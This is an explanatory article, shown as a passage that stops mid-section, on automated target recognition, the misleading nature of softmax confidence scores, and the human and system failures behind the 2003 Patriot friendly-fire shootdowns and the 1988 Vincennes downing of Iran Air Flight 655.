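# Confidence in automated target recognition and the lessons of friendly-fire incidents

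## How weapons identify targets and what a confidence score means

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as missile, aircraft or tank. It is one part of combat identification, the process people and machines use to decide whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Armed forces rely on ATR because their weapons can hit targets too far away for people to see, and because some targets arrive too fast for people to judge unaided. Errors in combat identification can lead to fratricide, or friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

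In March 2003, the crew of a Patriot battery in Kuwait, part of the US Army's long-range air defence, saw a symbol on their radar display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. It was coming straight at them, and the object did not answer a radio query. Waiting could get the crew killed if the symbol was right, but firing would kill the people on board if the object was an aircraft on its way home. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired on the object, which was the Tornado.

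### From detection to engagement

That minute came late in a longer sequence. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), describes how units surveil the airspace, detect an object, track and identify it, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. People can watch most of this process but have less opportunity to change it.

Detection means that a sensor has picked up something of possible military interest. Patriot's radar covers a sector rather than the full circle, so commanders choose beforehand which way it faces, but the crew doesn't choose what appears there. Successive detections of one moving object form a track, which the computer uses to work out speed, height and heading. The operator sees the track as a moving symbol and can call up its history. This history can have gaps. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding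 Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, part of a 1993 report for the US Congress, two aircraft flying close together can merge into one echo, and radar may lose an aircraft behind a mountain. When a separate echo reappears, the crew can't tell from radar alone which airfield the aircraft came from.

Next the system has to work out what the object is and whose it is, which the Army treats as separate questions. Classification establishes the object's type, model or nationality, and identification establishes whether it is friendly or hostile. On the ground, answering the first question may not answer the second. A gunner may work out that a warm blob is a vehicle, then that it is a tank, then that the tank is Soviet-built, and still not know which side it is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks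 as the Iraqi enemy. For an incoming missile, classification almost settles identification. Nobody expects a friendly anti-radiation missile to be flying at a friendly radar, so an object classified as one is also taken to be hostile, and a mistake about its type becomes a mistake about its allegiance.

Patriot classifies every target as unknown, friendly or hostile, and according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the "hostile" label allows a launch. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) says the crew sees green lights for friends, amber for unknowns and red for hostiles. One officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires. They can repeat the radio query, look at the track's history, or ask the crew of a radar aircraft what they see. Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10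 to 60 for the officer's checks, and 20 to pick a launcher and load data into the missile. These are rough figures from course slides, so they deserve little weight as measurements, but their proportions seem plausible. In these estimates only the officer's checks vary in length, and a crew in a hurry can shorten them.

Threat evaluation predicts what the object will hit and when, and weapons assignment picks the launcher. Engagement runs from launch to impact, and a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that people contribute most earlier, just after the radar has classified the object. They can then add context that the radar lacks, such as that a strike package is due back or that aircraft usually return by this route. A crew with poor communications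 has little such context to add. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a mistaken attack usually results from a series of errors, and that correct information reaching the shooter at any point in the series can prevent it.

### Programmed criteria and learned classifiers

In older air defence systems, engineers write the classification rule. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Patriot's criteria included speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The Ministry of Defence also lists the absence of a reply to the radio query. Such a rule is roughly a list of conditions that must all be met. For example, the system might label an object an anti-radiation missile if its speed is between two limits, its descent is steeper than a set angle and it does not reply. Any object that meets the conditions gets the same label, whether its measurements are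 well within the limits or only just inside them. Wider limits catch more kinds of missile but also more aircraft, and in 2003 Patriot's limits were wide enough to include a jet descending towards its base.

A neural network learns from labelled examples, such as radar images of known vehicles, rather than using limits written by engineers. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the change in one branch of the field, recognising objects in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Researchers there began with physical models of how objects scatter radar waves, moved on to hand-designed features, and then let networks learn the features from data. The surrounding stages changed less. A classical design from 1993 screens out empty background, separates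 real targets from clutter and then assigns a class, and the 2026 paper still divides the task into detection followed by classification.

In most recorded incidents where a machine misidentified the target, it was applying programmed criteria, not a neural network. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) reviews cases from 1994 to 2024 and describes none in which a neural network made the identification. In the deadliest, pilots misidentified two helicopters by eye. Newdick wrote the article the day three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait to apparent friendly fire, before the cause was known. An error rate for learned classifiers therefore cannot be estimated from the historical record.

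The lessons that can carry over are mostly about the people around the machine, especially the operator, who has to stay alert through long quiet periods, know when to doubt the system, and step in within seconds. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, but objects to the idea that better technology makes the old experience irrelevant. A better classifier does not make the operator's job easier, and if it errs less often, the operator gets less practice at catching its errors.

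The technical remedies transfer less well to trained networks. A reviewer can read a programmed limit, see that it is too wide and tighten it, but a trained network has no such limit to read, so engineers have to look for its faults mainly by testing. A network also gives a confidence score with its answer, which a list of criteria does not, and the score is easy to misread.

### What an IFF reply proves

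Identification friend or foe (IFF) works like a password. An interrogator near the radar sends a coded radio query towards an aircraft, and the aircraft's transponder replies. In the Mark XII system that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, the query is sent at 1.03 GHz and the reply at 1.09 GHz. The interrogator's antenna points where the radar points, so the operator can match the reply to the right echo. The pattern of pulses in the query indicates its type, or mode. An ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different replies, enough to tell one aircraft from another. Civil air traffic control uses the same format. Mode 4, reserved for military use, encrypts the query, and the transponder replies only to valid queries.

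A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply has too many possible explanations to be good evidence that it is hostile. A civilian or allied aircraft may carry no compatible transponder, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. Pilots sometimes switch the transponder off; several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam because they feared its replies would give them away. A transponder can also fail without the crew knowing. The Ministry of Defence found that certain power failures in the Tornado's IFF might not show in the cockpit.

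The fault may also lie with the side sending the IFF query. The Patriot battery in Kuwait had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. In 2024, the sailors on watch aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was not working, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

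An aircraft that fails to answer an identification query may still be more likely to be friendly than hostile. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 aircraft cross a battery's sector, 990 of them are friendly, and 2% of the friendly aircraft and all of the enemy aircraft fail to answer. About 20 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy aircraft would then be silent, so about two-thirds of the silent aircraft would be friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned similarly that in wars where the United States controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and a missing reply probably does not justify firing.

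A crew can also count a missing identification reply twice. Patriot used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile. A crew that sees the missile label and then notices that the track has not replied may think it has two independent reasons to fire, even though the label is already partly based on the missing reply.

### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The mode therefore determines what happens if the crew does nothing, which matters a good deal when they have a minute or less to act. It also shifts engagement authority, the right to order fire, which may rest with a particular person, a unit or, in effect, the automatic mode itself.

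A reposted copy of an early Patriot manual from the U.S. Army (2016) lists automatic and manual identification modes alongside the two engagement modes. An operator may therefore approve every launch even though the computer alone decided that the target was hostile. In that case, requiring human approval for each shot is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the setting was fairly uncluttered and the tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all. Crews did use it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley accepts that reason, but he objects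 in *Patriot Wars* that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement once it is running. Semi-automatic mode does not guarantee human control either, since a poorly trained crew that approves whatever it sees has in practice made the system automatic.

### The softmax score

A neural network that sorts objects into classes first produces one raw number per class. Designers usually convert these into confidence scores between 0 and 1 with the softmax function. For K classes with raw outputs z₁ to z_K, the score of class i is

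$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Taking the exponential of each raw output makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1. For example, a classifier with three classes, missile, fighter and helicopter, might produce raw outputs of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 54.60, 7.39 and 1.65, with a total of 63.64. The scores are then 0.858 for missile, 0.116 for fighter and 0.026 for helicopter. A display might show "missile, 86%".

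Suppose the radar now picks up a weather balloon, for which the classifier has no class, and the raw outputs are −1.0, −3.0 and −4.5, each 5 lower than before. The exponentials fall to 0.368, 0.050 and 0.011, but their total falls in the same proportion, so the scores are again 0.858, 0.116 and 0.026, and the operator again sees "missile, 86%". Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. If all three are low because the object resembles nothing the network was trained on, the scores don't show it.

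The scores must add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of the classes. With three classes, the top score is therefore always at least one third. Adding an "other" class helps with the kinds of objects that engineers included in its training data, but may do little for the rest. Real networks don't always produce outputs as tidy as those in this example, but they are often overconfident on unfamiliar data because of both their training and the formula.

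So 0.86 is one class's share of a fixed total that the classifier divides among the classes it can choose from. It means an 86% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, so that answers with that score are correct 86% of the time. Engineers have to measure this on data like those the system will meet in use. Even a calibrated score of 0.86 for "fighter" gives only the probability that the aircraft is a fighter, not the probability that it is hostile.

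### False hostiles and missed threats

A false hostile is a friendly, civilian or non-existent object that the system or its crew classes as an enemy. A missed threat is an enemy that they class as harmless or act on too late. They can also label an object "unknown". What happens then depends on the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when a unit may fire.

| What is really there | Classed as hostile | Classed as friendly or neutral | Left as unknown |
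|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy | Correct; the unit may engage | Missed threat | Missed threat, if the rules say to hold fire |
| A friend, a civilian or nothing at all | False hostile; risk of fratricide or civilian deaths | Correct; the unit holds fire | Same result as a false hostile, if the rules say to fire |

Commanders cannot eliminate both errors with the same sensor and classifier, because demanding more evidence before firing spares more friends but lets more enemies through. The Office of Technology Assessment compares two ways of balancing these risks. An aircraft carrier is a very valuable target that one attacker could cripple, so in wartime its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area have further layers of defence behind them, and assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly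 until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

Fear also affects how much evidence a shooter needs before firing. A shooter who feels safe can wait for near-certainty, but one who expects to die in the next few seconds may fire unless there is strong evidence that the target is not an enemy. Bertuccelli roughly estimates that a missile a Patriot crew lets through might kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft might kill fewer than ten. Given those figures, a crew could justify firing on quite weak evidence, provided the object really might be a missile of that kind. An anti-radiation missile aimed at one radar threatens far fewer people than a ballistic missile aimed at a city, so a firing threshold chosen for defending the city would be much too low for defending the radar.

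## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against an anti-radiation missile aimed at its radar, but it had no air defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot crews nevertheless shot down two aircraft within a fortnight, killing three aircrew, because the system misidentified each aircraft as a missile.

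The US government classified the full reports of its inquiries. The public record consists of a British accident summary, some short American statements and researchers' accounts. These sources differ in places, including on whether anyone ordered the launch in the second shootdown.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was the second of a pair of RAF Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 it was at 17,938 feet and the pilot had just begun to descend when the Patriot missile struck, according to the Ministry of Defence. Both crew members died instantly.

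The jet looked like a missile because it was descending. A ballistic missile follows an arc like a thrown ball, which a radar can easily tell from level flight, but an anti-radiation missile slopes down towards its target much like an aircraft coming in to land. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, makes this point in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Patriot's programmers had also based their criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

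The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It put the time available for the decision at one minute. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, a longer interval that need not conflict with the inquiry's figure. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, mentions in passing a decision time of less than 10 seconds, which does conflict. The RAF inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

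The battery was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Scharre explains the isolation a little differently, writing that the crew had left their own battalion for one with newer equipment, and that their set, which was older than the one they had trained on, could not exchange data with the rest. In either case, the crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with it they would more likely have recognised a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

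A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. At 1.30 that morning an American sergeant had thrown a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base, and the battery had sent soldiers to guard its perimeter, which left three people in the command trailer. The lieutenant radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but she could learn little from their replies because their radars may not have been positioned to detect it.

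IFF failed on both sides. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but the crew lacked Mode 1 codes, and poor communications may have made these harder to get. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 on the aircraft, ZG710, before engine start and found it working, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 responded to any query during the mission. It judged a power supply failure the most likely cause and concluded that the navigator had not switched the transponder off.

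Scharre leaves open the possibility that the aircrew turned off their IFF transponder over Iraq and forgot to turn it back on. The inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, so Scharre goes too far when he writes that the battery could not have seen a working signal because it lacked the codes. The missing Mode 1 codes removed a second chance to identify the aircraft, though perhaps a slim one, since a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too.

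The airmen had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew the transponder had failed. They had checked their IFF switches, but these showed only how the transponder was set, not whether it was replying.

The crew on the ground broke no rules. The self-defence rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the RAF inquiry faulted those rules for not preventing a friendly aircraft from being classified as such a missile and attacked. The Cove adds that the battery was under "weapons tight", an order that permits fire only at targets identified as hostile, but here the identification came from the computer. The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.

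Some early reports partly blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cited a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The later inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that the people who wrote them had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were.

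The American finding was much narrower than the British one. U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The findings are compatible, but someone relying only on the American one would repair the transponder and leave Patriot unchanged.

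*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, argues against explaining such losses through broken parts. It uses a model in which accidents most often happen when the people or machines in control have a wrong picture of what they are controlling. The model fits this case well because the transponder is the only part that the RAF inquiry believed had broken, and most of the other factors concern why nobody in the trailer could tell that it had.

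### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy one. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that pilots already disliked flying in airspace that Patriots were watching because the radars locked on to them so often.

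In this incident, a real American anti-radiation missile flew at a Patriot. This also undercuts the assumption that such a missile must be an enemy's, which had led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army required Patriot units to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, though some kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Units also kept their launchers on standby, so batteries could track targets but not fire. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

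On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Patriot units were positioned along the main road to Baghdad instead of spread over an area as they normally would be, so their radars may have overlapped. A Patriot display showed what looked like a ballistic missile heading for American troops. In Hawley's account the track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference.

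The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Scharre says it fired two missiles. Both were PAC-3s, a type that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own seeker as it gets close. The seekers were searching for a ballistic missile but detected one of the Hornets. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles coming, called out over the radio and tried to evade them, but both hit his aircraft.

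White's transponder was working, according to Scharre, and Patriot's radar showed the Hornet as an aircraft. This made no difference because the system had launched at a supposed missile. Better identification of the Hornet would not have saved White unless someone had also checked what was flying near that supposed missile.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the Hornet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was aimed at it. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary mentions neither interference nor automatic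 fire.

Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's review of both shootdowns and read documents from the inquiries, which counts in his favour. But his detailed version dates from 2017, and his 2007 report describes the Hornet simply as misclassified as a ballistic missile. Scharre's account agrees with Hawley's, but it is weak corroboration because Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 paper. A false track would explain how crews mistook a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command never explained. Hawley calls the director's words "tantamount to an order to engage", and the writer of a brief summary could well have recorded them as an order. Hawley's version seems more likely, though the public evidence is not conclusive.

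According to Ding, when Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile trajectory, which crews call a ghost track. If this happened near Karbala, the two accounts overlap more than they seem to, since the Hornet may have helped to create the false track that led to its pilot's death. The second battery's report would then have been poor confirmation of the first, because the two radars would have produced the error together.

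The accounts of blame also differ but can be reconciled. According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that there was enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command eventually announced that nobody would be disciplined, although its summary found, without giving details, that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

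### Why the standby rule failed

According to Hawley, whether Patriot fired at a track depended on two settings: the engagement mode for that type of threat and the status of the launchers.

| Type of threat and mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile, semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for an operator to approve |
| Ballistic missile, automatic | No launch | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

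Nothing fired in either mode while the launchers were on standby. For an anti-radiation missile, the order to end standby prepared the battery and a person still had to approve the shot, but for a ballistic missile the same order released the shot. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

Commanders wanted a second look at the track, but no step required anyone to examine it again. The natural reaction to an incoming missile was to get the launchers ready, which removed the safeguard just when it was needed.

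The Army had also designed its precautions around the previous accident. Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the Army required operator approval for targets with that label, but not for those labelled ballistic missiles. Scharre writes that there was no evidence at the time that the system might mistake aircraft for ballistic missiles. Hawley, however, reported in 2007 that operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify tracks. Crews were never taught this in training, and users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

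Patriot later received a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Like standby, it prevents automatic fire, but operators must explicitly consent to engaging a particular track. A crew can therefore ready its launchers without consenting to fire.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of will to fix it. It also found that the coalition's air defence systems did not share what they detected. They lacked the links and the ability to match one radar's track to another's, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The last shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Crews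 ran a largely automatic system and had learned to trust it, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war.

In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that, with about 60 batteries on the ground, there were potentially millions of occasions for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur at least once.

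Of the proposed remedies, only more operator control over what the battery does plainly applies to both shootdowns. A reliable Mode 4 would have saved the Tornado, but would probably not have helped White, whose transponder worked. Sharing more data would also have helped the Tornado. But near Karbala, where White was shot down, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, and according to Central Command that contact spread the mistake.

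The task force nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts and the ninth was a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. The missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, but their short range made them hard to stop. Patriots did not engage six other Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were predicted to land, a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

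According to Scharre, the lieutenant of the battery that shot down the Tornado stayed at her post, and the battery hit another ballistic missile the following night. By the end of the war, it had made 45% of all the successful intercepts. A crew that had learned to doubt every missile symbol might have spared the Tornado but let through one of the missiles this battery intercepted. In 1991, a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia.

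Estimates of friendly fire as a share of Patriot engagements differ. Hawley counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. Scharre and Ding also count the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire, and get three in 12, or 25%. Neither figure is a good measure of the danger to pilots, because both depend on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriots had engaged 90 ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two shootdowns would have been about 2% of engagements, but the danger to pilots would have been no lower.

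### Automatic mode and the 1992 warning

An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode reused the control logic from Safeguard, in which people gave permission to begin and the computer then ran the battle. Patriot included the mode because the logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley had worked on studies that argued automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The 1991 Gulf War weakened that argument inside the Army, because Patriot seemed to have beaten the Scuds in automatic mode and the reports of close calls with friendly aircraft remained anecdotal. In 1992, at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, Hawley reviewed the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged caution on the people developing the system and its training,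 without success, and set out his case in *The Human Side of Automation*, a paper he did not publish at the time. Meanwhile, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

About 12 years later, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for this remark, and the warning about automatic mode applies to only one of the two cases. Automatic fire brought down the F/A-18, but a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The broader warning against trusting the system too readily applies to both, and the official findings support it. The Army's inquiry criticised crew training for "rote drills", and the RAF inquiry found that crews had been taught to trust the system.

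Ding traces the failures further back, to how the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the contractor, developed Patriot in a fixed sequence from requirements to testing, and soldiers could comment only near the end, when changing the design was too expensive. The designers left operators to handle whatever the automation could not, and nobody tested beforehand whether they could. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information.

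This view seems too pessimistic about the Tornado. The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have corrected the label, and whether a crew waits depends largely on its training. The view is more convincing for the F/A-18. A better-trained director might have remembered the batteries' mode, but a design in which an order to get ready can never cause a launch works even when people forget.

### What changed after 2003

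The quickest and most drastic change came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Army Patriot units. After White's death, it took away their engagement authority completely, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No Patriot fired again during the campaign. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, which Hawley puts down to luck, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

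A narrower rule ending only self-defence fire would have given up little protection, judging by that war, because none of the 11 engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile. But it would not have covered both accidents. Patriot had labelled White's Hornet, or the ghost near it, a ballistic missile, and the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a live IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that its cockpit warning would light up for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures address the problem faced by ZG710's crew, who saw nothing wrong from the cockpit.

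The Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command and began teaching crews to question the system and check its classifications. It also developed new software and a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center to give more people a fuller picture before anyone fired. The center reflected the view that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. When the Army tested the package in 2006, Hawley's team found the test unit poorly prepared, and simulated friendly-fire shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's own evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the training standard provided. The request to release the software to units mostly left out these problems.

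Training changed less than equipment did. In work with soldiers from a serving unit, Hawley's team showed that repeated practice on hard cases under expert instructors worked well. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to reorganise its courses around that method. It also kept moving people on before they were proficient, although Hawley cites research that such jobs take several years to learn. In 2017 he reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software, especially when crews faced unscripted situations they had not seen before.

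## Misidentification aboard USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

In the Patriot shootdowns, crews acted on wrong information from their system. Two US Navy cruisers, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, shot down aircraft for different reasons. Both used Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis tracks many objects at once and shows operators the position, speed, height and IFF replies of each. The crew had to work out what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do this.

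Crowe's remark comes from the papers of the official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team could check the crew's recollections against the Vincennes's tapes, which had recorded every track second by second and the buttons most operators pressed.

### The loss of Iran Air Flight 655

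By the summer of 1988, Iran and Iraq had been attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf for four years, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Gulf. An Iraqi aircraft had struck the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987. The Navy then told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. In late June 1988, Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with airlines. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

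On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser approached them and opened fire at 10.13 a.m. Iranian time. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late and on a route towards the gunfight. The ship's radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. A standing order required American ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label.

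The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of it on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment across the combat information center, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Rogers turned the firing key at 10.24, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles away, killing everyone on board.

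### The IFF code from another aircraft

From take-off until the missiles struck, the airliner's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III, the mode that air traffic controllers use. Military aircraft can also send Mode III, so the crew could not tell from this reply alone whether the aircraft was civilian. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could send it. Yet about three minutes after take-off, the sailor who supervised identification announced a Mode II reply with code 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

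The Mode II reply may well have been real, but it did not come from the airliner. The Vincennes's main computer queried tracks automatically once a minute and matched each IFF reply to a track. It never matched a Mode II reply to the airliner. The supervisor could also query by hand through a separate indicator, which picked up replies from a small area that he had to position himself. He placed this area over Bandar Abbas when the airliner appeared there, and kept the airliner's track selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the area stayed over the airport, so the indicator could still pick up replies from there.

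A military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered the query. Its reply would normally have been hard to pick up at that distance, but that day a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio signals much further than usual. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed a stray reply to the wrong aircraft.

The F-14 label spread within a minute. The supervisor reported a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large shared screen, and an officer told the regional commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. The commander agreed that the Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first. The commander's staff did not have time to check the identification, so the approval did not independently confirm it.

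The crew had two chances to correct the label but did not. First, a sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. Then an officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

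On an ordinary day, an unidentified aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas was more likely to be civilian than military. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the airport over the previous eight days, and other fighters had flown about two a day in early June, whereas airlines had scheduled ten flights for 3 July. The gunfight made a fighter more likely than usual, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a clash with American forces in April. Rogers gave the April flights as one of his reasons for firing, but did not mention the number of airliners.

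Like a missing IFF reply, several of his other reasons were as consistent with an airliner as with an F-14. The aircraft ignored the warnings, but five of the nine were sent on a military frequency, and Fogarty found that warnings of this kind did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. It gave off no detectable radar signals, but the angle of a climbing airliner can hide its weather radar. It was about three miles off the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide.

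### The change of track number

The airliner's track number changed during the encounter. The Vincennes's computer first assigned it 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was reporting the same aircraft as 4131 over Link 11, the data link between the ships. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

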